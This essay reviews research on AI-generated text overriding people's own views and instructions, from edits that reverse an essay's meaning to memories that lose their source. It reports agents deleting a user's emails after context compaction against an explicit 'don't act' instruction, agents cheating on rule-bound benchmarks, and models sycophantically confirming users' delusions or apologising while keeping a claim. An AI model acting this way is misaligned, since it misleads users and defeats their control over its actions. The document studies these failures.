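Factual errors seem to have been easier to notice. Participants reported correcting factual content in about 31% of the drafts, and one changed "Zoom" to a WhatsApp video call. They had just typed in the details themselves, so they knew what the draft should contain.

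*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), an older pair of experiments with 30 and 96 participants, found a weaker sense of ownership. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text that a model had generated for them, but they also did not publicly name the AI as its author. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs. This may explain why people in the later study felt more ownership, since they had planned the content and edited the result. If so, the feeling of ownership partly reflects the work an author has put in, and she can feel it even when the text remains closer to the model's style than to hers.

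### Edits that change the meaning

In 2021 a university student concluded in an essay on self-driving cars that their advantages did not outweigh their disadvantages, and that America was therefore perhaps not ready for them. Researchers later asked Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to revise the essay for grammar. Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but removed the "perhaps", and wrote that the country had to wait only until it could introduce the cars efficiently enough to benefit from them. It also added a prediction that the tension of the transition would last until production costs fell.

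The student's sentences had no grammatical errors. The revision swapped the two sides of the comparison, which reversed the student's reason. That reason no longer supports the conclusion, because a technology whose drawbacks don't outweigh its benefits is worth adopting. The new ending also turns the student's doubt about whether the cars are worth having into a question of timing.

The passage comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which used 86 student essays that predate ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments, so the researchers could give the same first drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compare the models' revisions with the students' own. They tried five instructions, labelled general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion and expansion.

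To measure changes in meaning, the researchers converted each essay into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near one another. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, to a region where no student's essay lay. Embeddings also respond to vocabulary and tone, so some of this movement reflects changes in wording rather than meaning. When given the general instruction, for example, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which made the essays less personal.

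The size of the shift depended heavily on what the models received. The expert's comments asked for changes in content as well as style, and the remark about production costs may have come from them. When the researchers left the comments out, grammar edits moved the essays only about a third as far. The instruction labelled "minimal" told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Without comments, GPT-5 mini produced a shift of 0.240 under that instruction and 0.051 under the grammar instruction. An author who asks only for grammar corrections therefore seems to run a much smaller risk than one who asks for a rewrite. But a small average shift doesn't rule out reversals like the one above, because a measure of the whole essay would hardly register two swapped words in one sentence.

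#### The rise in neutral essays

The same paper reports that heavy use of a model led to a nearly 70% increase in neutral essays. In this separate trial, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 28 used it little or only for information and advice, and 27, the heavy users, had it write much of the essay. A different model then classed each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without a model.

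The 70% increase is relative. If 30 in 100 essays had been neutral without a model, about 51 in 100 would have been neutral with heavy use. Participants also chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. The questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, not money, so nobody knows what the participants thought about money beforehand. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays failed to convey the users' actual opinions, but the trial can't establish that.

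#### When the author has already written her own version

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having people write first. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating from 0 to 100, bullet points and a full paragraph. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote another paragraph from one of those inputs. The researchers asked the writers to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

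The writers changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually very little. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own for explaining their opinion to someone. In about half of those cases, or a third of all cases, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better.

Readers who knew nothing about the models formed a different impression from the two versions. On scales from 0 to 100, the model's paragraph made a writer seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, as well as 23.4 points more informative. The shift was smaller when the model had more of the writer's own text to work with:

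| What the model received | Average shift in readers' ratings (points) |
|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| The full paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 |
| The full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

The analyst's notes are closest to the bullet points.

These results don't prove that the model's paragraphs misrepresented anyone, because they were compared with the writer's own paragraph, and someone who writes timidly may hold stronger views than her prose suggests. But most writers said they did not want a model to make them seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues warned another group of writers about these effects before they edited and again before they chose, and the warnings made no reliable difference to either decision.

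Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect either. Generating several paragraphs and selecting the one that a trained program judged closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by more than half. But writers then preferred the model's version 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without the selection. The selected paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident; text that seems clear and confident to readers also tends to seem more extreme. The stakes were low throughout, and people writing under their own names might edit more carefully.

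The two studies seem to disagree, since heavy use of a model went with neutral essays in one and more extreme opinions in the other. One likely reason is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the model a position to express. The people writing about money could give it only the question, and a model without a position may well discuss both sides. In both cases, the text can express a stronger or weaker opinion than its author would have expressed alone.

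#### Peer reviews

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, because professionals might be expected to take more care. A detection program had classed 21% of the conference's reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one AI-generated review and one written by a person.

Generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 for human reviews. (The abstract describes this 0.3 difference as a full point.) About 14% of the human reviews listed lack of clarity among a paper's main weaknesses, compared with about 6% of the generated ones, which paid more attention to whether a method would scale.

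Different people were responsible for the two reviews of each paper, so the comparison doesn't show that a model changed what any reviewer meant. Reviewers who use a model to generate their reviews may already be more lenient, and some may never have formed a view of the paper. The conference still receives each review as the judgement of a named expert.

### Beliefs that move with the text

Some interviewees in *Reactive Writers* noticed their position shifting while they wrote, but 19 interviews can't show how common this is. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested for such shifts in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Three of its researchers also worked on *Reactive Writers*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

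*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some alone and others with suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. After one short essay, the views of those who had seen suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the pro-testing position, on a five-point scale, than the views of those who wrote alone.

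To test whether the arguments in the suggestions had persuaded people on their merits, the researchers had a third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so information alone doesn't explain the whole shift.

The second experiment measured each person's opinion weeks before the writing task. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. People who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people without it did not move. Neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor telling others straight afterwards reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't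 just change how you write*.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them.

The shift is better established than its cause. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of it to people writing the assistant's views into their own essays. After writing something, a person may change her opinion to match it, or infer her opinion from the text. Alternatively, the assistant's points may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

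The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggested text, so counting the words a writer accepted would underestimate the assistant's influence. Writing may still have contributed to the shift, because people can put a suggested idea into their own words, as the sessions in *Reactive Writers* indicate.

Both experiments used deliberately biased assistants and measured opinions soon after the task, so nobody knows how long the change lasts. They also concerned political opinions, so they don't show whether suggestions can change what a writer believes about something she witnessed, such as when the lorries began arriving late.

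Science News reports that Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before using AI, so he knows the initial idea is his. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also wrote down their own thoughts first but still usually preferred the model's version, so a first draft helps only if the author goes back to it.

### Which of these changes are authority inversion?

A change of wording rarely meets the three conditions of conflict, outcome and evidence. "Fulfilment disruption" is worse English than "late lorries", but it doesn't contradict anything the analyst believes. The exceptions are when the exact words matter, as in a quotation from a driver, or when she has told the model to leave a passage alone.

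A change of meaning can meet all three. The student had the best evidence of what they thought about self-driving cars, while the model had only the draft and an expert's comments. If the student had handed in the revised version without noticing the reversal, readers would have taken it as the student's argument, and the student would have had to answer for it. The team meeting exposed the conflict over March and April, but people have no reason to meet about a reversal they haven't noticed.

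If the author notices the change and prefers it, there is no inversion, because she has revised her own statement. But it is hard to tell whether she noticed. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, although most disliked that idea in general. They may have accepted this because the prose was clearer. They may also have approved a paragraph that read well without seeing which phrase made their opinion sound stronger, and a general warning would not have helped them identify it.

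Authority inversion is hardest to identify when the author's beliefs have changed, because she now sincerely agrees with the text. If she changed her mind because a suggestion contained a good argument, nothing has gone wrong. The weaker effect of the static list suggests that good arguments were not the whole explanation, but it can't show which individuals had good reasons to change their minds. For matters of fact, a written record helps. If the analyst comes to believe and defend the draft's claim that the delays began in April, but her notes put the first late deliveries in March, she has accepted the text over her own record.

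### What about human editors?

Human editors also change texts, sometimes drastically, and politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote. If this doesn't undermine the authority of the writer or speaker, a model's edits may not either. Some of the evidence leaves that possibility open. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with students revising their own essays, so their study doesn't show that a model changes more than a professional editor would. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* found that people gave similar justifications for their claims of authorship whether they believed the ghostwriter was a person or an AI.

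Editors change texts too, so not every generated sentence is a loss of authority. That doesn't excuse turning the student's reason into its opposite. An editor who did that after agreeing to fix an essay's grammar would have made a serious mistake. Good editors also ask the author about sentences they find doubtful. A model can do this as well, but in most of these experiments it only returned finished text.

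Editors also differ from one another more than these models did. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT never shifted readers' impressions significantly in opposite directions, and the three models that revised the student essays all shifted them in the same direction. If several analysts at the retailer drafted their reports with such models, the models might give the reports the same emphasis, which a manager could mistake for independent agreement among the analysts.

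## How a model's own behaviour invites or discourages deference

In a conversation, unlike in most of the writing experiments, the model replies to what the person says about its text. Suppose the analyst objects to the sentence about April while she is still drafting. The model could insist on April, apologise and change it to March, tell her that nothing in her notes supports April, or ignore her objection and write a message for her to send to her manager.

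Researchers have described such behaviour in detail but have rarely varied it to see how people respond. Most of the evidence therefore shows what models do when users defer or object, not whether that behaviour caused the deference.

### Verdicts and ready-made messages

*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. It measures how often conversations were of a kind that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. The paper calls this *disempowerment potential*, and measures potential rather than actual effects because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values.

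To protect privacy, one Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then worked from generated summaries of similar conversations. The rates of "severe" ratings below come from Anthropic's own account of the study.

| Kind of potential | Typical behaviour by the model | Severe potential | Signs of an actual effect |
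|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Confirming doubtful beliefs, or being precise about things nobody can know | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | Declaring a partner "toxic", or an action right or wrong | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | Writing complete messages or plans for personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so it can exceed the severe rate. Each kind of severe potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If no conversation had more than one kind, about one in 700 had severe potential. At 100 million conversations a day, severe reality distortion potential alone would appear in about 76,000.

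Personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. These figures are approximate because a model rated the conversations on a four-level scale. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but it could still have mistaken moderate for severe.

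In conversations about relationships, the model sometimes told users that their partner was manipulative or that they must leave, although it had heard only one side. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending. Users appeared to send them with little or no change and then came back for the next one.

The researchers also rated how far users projected authority onto the model. A mild case might be "you're the expert on this", and a severe one a promise to submit completely to the model's wisdom. Most often, users treated the model as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Severe authority projection occurred in about one conversation in 3,900. Some of these users may not have meant it, since the summaries mention role-play. The classifier also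 wrongly flagged conversations in which the model acted as the user's servant.

Among conversations with disempowerment potential, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when the user also projected authority onto the model. This doesn't show that the model encouraged users to do so. Users typically asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". Anthropic has an interest in emphasising its users' choices, but the summaries do show users asking for verdicts and scripts. To test the model's influence, researchers would need to give similar users different replies, such as a finished message for some and a question about what they wanted to say for others.

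### When potential becomes harm

A model can be in a position to disempower someone without harming them. *Who's in Charge?* compares this to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own health, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest. Similarly, someone who asks for a break-up message and gets one that says exactly what they meant has lost nothing.

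The researchers found some evidence that potential had turned into harm. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that the model had written or coached, to partners, former partners or relatives, and then regretted it. The summary of these cases includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (A model wrote the summaries, and their quotations are illustrative, not exact.)

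These cases may be the closest real conversations come to authority inversion. If a user's intuition was against sending the message, it conflicted with the model's version, and the user sent that version anyway. The user also knew more about the relationship than the model did. But many of the messages had led to rejection or a worse argument, and people may remember doubts more clearly after a bad result. The summaries don't show how strongly the users had objected beforehand.

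Most users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory kept believing it, so regret is a poor indicator of false beliefs. People may also regret a message without returning to tell the chatbot. For both reasons, the researchers think their figures underestimate the harm.

#### An increase without a known cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to study change over time the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

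Personal subjects became more common over that year, but the share also rose within those subjects, so the change of topics can't be the whole explanation. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have given people fewer plain failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. The data can't separate these explanations.

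### Standing firm and giving way

When a user disagrees with a model, the model can err by giving way to a user who is wrong, which is a form of sycophancy, or by overriding a user who is right. Either error could occur in the analyst's report. If she objects that the delays began in March, the model should give way, because her notes are its only source. If she insists that the three penalty payments come to €5,540, it should keep its own total and show her the addition.

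Making models firmer in general would therefore make them give way less often when they are right, but stand firm more often when they are wrong. Suppose users challenge 100 answers and are right about ten. A model that always stands firm makes ten errors, and one that always gives way makes 90. If the analyst challenges 100 statements about what she saw at the warehouse and is right about 90, the firm model makes 90 errors and the one that gives way makes ten.

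Alnasser and colleagues studied how 14 models respond to disagreement. They prepared 210 questions on seven subjects, including health, law and religion, each asking for a fact, an explanation or advice. After a model had answered, a scripted user challenged it in one of six ways:

- **Factual correction:** the claim is false.
- **Evidence or source:** the claim has no basis.
- **Competence:** the model doesn't understand the subject.
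- **Established knowledge:** the answer contradicts what experts accept.
- **Role:** the model has no right to give this advice.
- **Accountability:** the advice could cause harm.

Each challenge had mild, medium and strong versions. Not every challenge suited every question, so there were 2,310 combinations and 32,340 replies. Another model labelled each reply in four ways.

| What the label describes | Possible labels | Most common |
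|---|---|---|
| The original claim | Kept, softened, dropped, replaced | Kept (65.0%) |
| Whose authority the reply relies on | The model's own, an outside expert or source, the user's | The model's own (75.0%) |
| The social response | Accommodating, neutral, resisting | Accommodating (85.1%) |
| Support for the claim | Bare assertion, reasoning, unnamed authority, named source | Reasoning (55.9%) |

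The labels are least reliable for the first row, where the labelling model agreed with a human expert on 70.9% of a sample and two human experts agreed with each other on 69.0%. Most of the difficulty was in judging how far a reply had softened its claim.

The models often sounded as if they were conceding when they were not. About a third of the replies contained an apology, but 58.7% of those kept the original claim. When a scripted user doubted the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall, one model replied "You are right!", repeated the same year and apologised for the error. Apologies appeared in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

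In that example the model had the right year, so the apology did little damage. The analyst would be worse off if the model apologised for the sentence about April and then returned it unchanged, because she might assume from the apology that the model had corrected it. Alnasser and colleagues warn of this risk, though no real users took part in their study.

#### Differences between models

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small older model, did so in 40%. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since some small models were very firm and leading models differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 yielded to the user's authority 26 percentage points more often than average. Grok 4.1 named a source for its claims 50 points more often than average, and Mistral 7B offered nothing but assertion 47 points more often than average. Alnasser and colleagues attribute such differences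 to choices in training. Developers update models often, so the individual figures will soon be out of date.

When a user is deciding whom to believe, a named source is more useful than firmness, because the user can check the source. Flip-or-hold tests record only whether a model changed its answer, so they would score a firm reply the same with or without a source.

About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that dropped its first answer was nearly always giving way to a user who was wrong. The study shows little about the error the analyst faces, in which the model keeps a wrong answer when the user is right. Its scripted users also never gave a reason for objecting, whereas the analyst could point to her notes.

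#### Agreement that sounds like authority

Sycophancy and deference can also reinforce each other. In the severe cases of reality distortion in *Who's in Charge?*, users typically suggested that someone was persecuting them or that they had a divine mission, and the model replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users took this agreement as proof from an authority, then built on the idea and asked for more confirmation. The model rarely invented claims outright. Someone who seems to be deferring to a model may therefore be accepting their own belief, restated more confidently.

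### Declining to answer

When a model declines to answer a question, the person has no answer to defer to, but the refusal may affect how they treat the model's other answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. For each decision, participants picked an option, saw the model's message and could then change their choice.

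The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a model that advised on every decision. They told the others that the model would advise only when its input was likely to help. For this second group, the model displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. On the last two decisions, the model advised everyone and recommended something other than the person's first choice.

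Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% accepted this advice if the model had always answered and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The two groups' responses differed by a statistically significant amount, and the difference depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how well they chose before seeing advice.

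The model's abstentions may have kept the confident group from tiring of its advice. When their first choice was wrong, those with a model that always gave advice accepted its recommendation 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. With the model that sometimes abstained, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. These figures come from only 182 answers. The confident group also found the task less mentally demanding when the model sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the difference in acceptance.

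The experiment can't show whether abstention protects people from bad advice, because the model's advice was always good. The researchers also chose at random which decisions it would skip, whereas a real system would be more likely to abstain when it was unsure. If a model abstains on the wrong questions, accepting more of its remaining answers could do harm. The analyst is a confident expert on her own warehouse visit, so the result suggests that she might be more receptive to a model's next claim, even a false one, if the model sometimes declined to answer.

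Models also decline by referring the user to somebody else. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, models whose advice was challenged referred the user to an outside expert or source in 57.3% of replies about health and 49.4% about law, but in less than 15% about politics or religion. Such a reply gives up the model's authority without giving it to the user, which makes sense when a doctor knows more than either the model or the user. It makes less sense for the retailer's analyst, because nobody outside the company knows more about when the lorries were late.

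### What training on approval rewards

Developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. Typically, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second program, called a *preference model*, learns to predict which one they would choose. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. People usually give their opinion straight away, so if someone likes a confident verdict but later regrets acting on it, the training data may record only that they liked it.

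The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit this concern. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for each of the three kinds. Approval fell below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own. It stayed above average where they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

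These ratings don't prove that people like to be overruled. A user may approve of a finished message only because it spared them an hour of worry. Each rating also covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

The researchers therefore tested directly whether a preference model favours disempowering answers. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out such answers, for example by asking the model what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times. The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N of these answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. The preference model has no influence when N is 1 and more influence as N increases, so if it favoured disempowering answers, they should have become more common.

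The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it neither rewarded disempowering answers much nor discouraged them. This supports the concern less than the users' ratings do, but it also means that this part of training would not correct the problem. The test is limited because another model judged which answers were disempowering and sometimes classified near-identical answers differently. In addition, all the answers came from a finished model, whose earlier training may already have made them alike.

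### What developers' guidelines say

Developers also train models on examples generated from written guidelines, which could counteract a model's tendency to seek approval. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, aims to "maximize users' autonomy" and rules out using the models for "undermining human autonomy". It ranks whose instructions a model should follow, from OpenAI's fixed rules down to the user's requests, and gives the model's own earlier messages no authority. This ranking covers decision authority, but not whom the user should believe when the model sounds more certain than they do.

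Other parts of OpenAI's Model Spec are more relevant to that question. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section discouraging language that could contribute to "emotional reliance on the assistant". An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "avoiding sycophancy" among the default behaviours, which users can change, and describes the whole Spec as a target that OpenAI's released models do not yet fully meet.

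Avoiding sycophancy would help with users who are wrong, but not with a user like the analyst, who is right and needs the model to treat her as the better source. Emotional reliance is also a separate problem, because she can defer to a draft without being attached to the program that wrote it.

In its account of the disempowerment study, Anthropic accepts that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient", because users also contribute to their own disempowerment by handing over decisions. Anthropic's safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss a user who asks for one harmless-looking message after another until the model is writing all of the user's messages.

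## How software gives generated text more weight than human instructions and writing

In the cases so far, a person read the generated text and decided whether to believe it. Software now often makes that decision without human review. An AI agent may continue from a summary it wrote after the user's own instructions have disappeared, and programs that rank or judge documents may favor generated text over human writing.

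### How an agent's history becomes a summary

A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond the text it receives. At each step of a task, an agent's software sends the model the history so far, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the contents of the files it has opened. The model can take in only a limited amount at once. This limit is its *context window*, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A long task eventually fills the window, and the software then shortens the history. This is *context compaction*, and it usually works like this:

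1. The software notices that the history has reached a set size, typically 90% to 95% of the window.
2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
3. It replaces the history with the summary.
4. The model continues from the summary, the developer's standing instructions and whatever the user types next.

Suppose the analyst gives an agent her notes and asks it to finish the report using the drivers' emails. Early on, she also tells it not to send the report to anyone until she has read it. Once the history runs to hundreds of pages, the software compacts it into a summary, which lists the finished sections and ends with "Next: correct the penalty total and send the report to the managers." This describes the task reasonably well but omits her condition. If she now types "carry on", the agent may send the report before she has read it.

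Her colleagues in the meeting heard her say March and chose not to believe her. The agent makes no such choice, because the text it works from no longer contains her instruction.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such instructions *side constraints*. If a user withdraws one, the goal stays the same but more ways of reaching it become acceptable. This may be why summaries lose side constraints. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. The model can continue without the analyst's condition, but not correctly.

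### The inbox experiment

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent the ability to list, read and delete emails, asked it to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, a scripted user told the agent to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything.

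The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The instruction survived in only 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because the sessions combined 20 random starting points with five ways of saying "continue", so they were not fully independent.

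In another version, the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. These are the experiment's clearest cases of authority inversion, because the agent acted against a user instruction that was in its context. The summary probably led it to do so. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

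The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, so the figures don't show how often today's leading models would do this.

### How many instructions survive

To test other instructions, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints and inserted them into histories of about 100,000 tokens, taken from chats, tool use and web research. On average, 17% survived compaction. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. Two methods without a written summary, one of which kept only the last five turns, lost every constraint.

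The researchers built each chat history artificially, by joining about 128 separate conversations, and placed the constraint at the beginning. A model could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired by the last, although it was worded to apply for the rest of the session. The researchers therefore also collected 126 constraints that programmers had written in real descriptions of software problems. No method kept more than 28.6% of these.

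Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. They identified 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and checked whether each appeared in the next summary.

| Instructions | Kept after compaction |
|---|---|
| Constraints inserted into long histories (Wang and colleagues) | 17% on average |
| Constraints in descriptions of software problems (Wang and colleagues) | At most 28.6% |
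| All constraints in real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 81% |
| – what to build | 93.8% |
| – how to work | 64.1% |
| – what to leave alone | 63.2% |

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from what each group counted. Salle and colleagues included descriptions of what to build, their largest category, while Wang and colleagues left out anything that defined the goal. The real sessions also came from a different agent, Claude Code, with different models. But even in those sessions, users lost more than a third of their instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, about six times the rate for features.

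In Wang and colleagues' tests, models kept a user's constraints more often when the user called them important or gave them late in the conversation. In one comparison, calling a constraint important raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3%, but the models still lost most constraints.

#### Benchmark scores

Agents mostly do no worse on standard tests despite losing so many instructions. Salle and colleagues gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour, and started compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same wherever compaction began. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing research papers when compaction began early, scoring 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when it came later.

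Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to how the tests work. The goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent saves its work in files. After compaction, the agent can open those files to see what it has done, but it can't look up a rule that appeared only in the conversation.

The program-rebuilding task included three such rules. Agents could not copy the original program, use the internet or base their version on the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The losses add up because the model writes each summary from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

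The missing rules don't seem to have caused agents to cheat, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in a summary, so the cheating could have caused some of the rules to go missing.

#### Keeping a separate list

Wang and colleagues tried a simple remedy in which a small second model reads only the user's messages, copies any constraints into a list and attaches the list to each summary. More than 90% of the constraints then survived in all three settings. The researchers also asked a model to choose between two answers, one of which respected the constraint. The model chose that answer about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Asking the summarising model to look out for constraints helped less, and fewer than 40% of those in the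 chat histories survived.

The list works partly because it keeps the user's instructions separate from the model's notes. It can't guarantee that the agent will follow them. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails despite a repeated instruction.

### Memories that lose their source

Many agents also store short notes, or memories, for later tasks, which can lead to the authority collapse that Zhan and colleagues identified. If an agent stores "The delays began after the April move," months later neither the agent nor the analyst can tell from the note whether she said this or the model suggested it.

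Zhan and colleagues' definition concerns what a claim may be used for, not whether it is true. A calendar program can show that Tuesday afternoon is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then. They write Π(ℓ) for the uses that a claim's source permits and Π̂(m) for the uses that the stored memory *m* implies. A false upgrade occurs when Π̂(m) includes a use that Π(ℓ) does not. Authority collapse occurs when the information needed to prevent a false upgrade is lost during storage.

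To measure it, they wrote 350 pairs of histories that differed only in who made a claim. In one history, for example, the user says they live in Seattle. In the other, somebody else says so and the user never confirms it. If both histories produce the memory "The user lives in Seattle", an agent may later update the user's profile based on someone else's unconfirmed claim.

They tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models and found false upgrades in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination avoided them only because it stored none of the unconfirmed claims. A single upgrade was enough for a combination to count, so the average rate is more informative. Across all unconfirmed claims, the models left out 74.0%, stored 8.2% with enough information about the source, and upgraded 17.8%. The models therefore lost the source of about two thirds of the unconfirmed claims they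 stored.

In the next test, models received memories directly and had to decide whether to act on them:

| What the model received | Acted without authority | Completed authorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The bare claim, with a warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source mentioned in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim, with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |

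With the bare claim, the models acted about equally often whether or not they had authority. The general warning made them act less often in both cases. Only the separate label greatly reduced unauthorised actions without reducing legitimate ones.

The researchers then tested the whole process from conversation to action, using a model to assign the labels. The model found the message that supported each memory, and the message's author determined the label. Without labels, the agent took unauthorised actions in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). With labels, it took none and completed 140 authorised tasks, compared with 139 without them.

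The perfect result comes from one set of models on tidy, constructed conversations. The labels also treated everything the user typed as authorised, though a real user might paste in a colleague's email without agreeing with it. Still, like a writer's source notes, the labels let software check where a claim came from before relying on it.

### Permissions and restrictions that nobody gave

Summaries can also add instructions. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave agents invented office and programming tasks. Each task had an official record of what the agent was allowed to do, and Chu compared the agents' summaries with that record.

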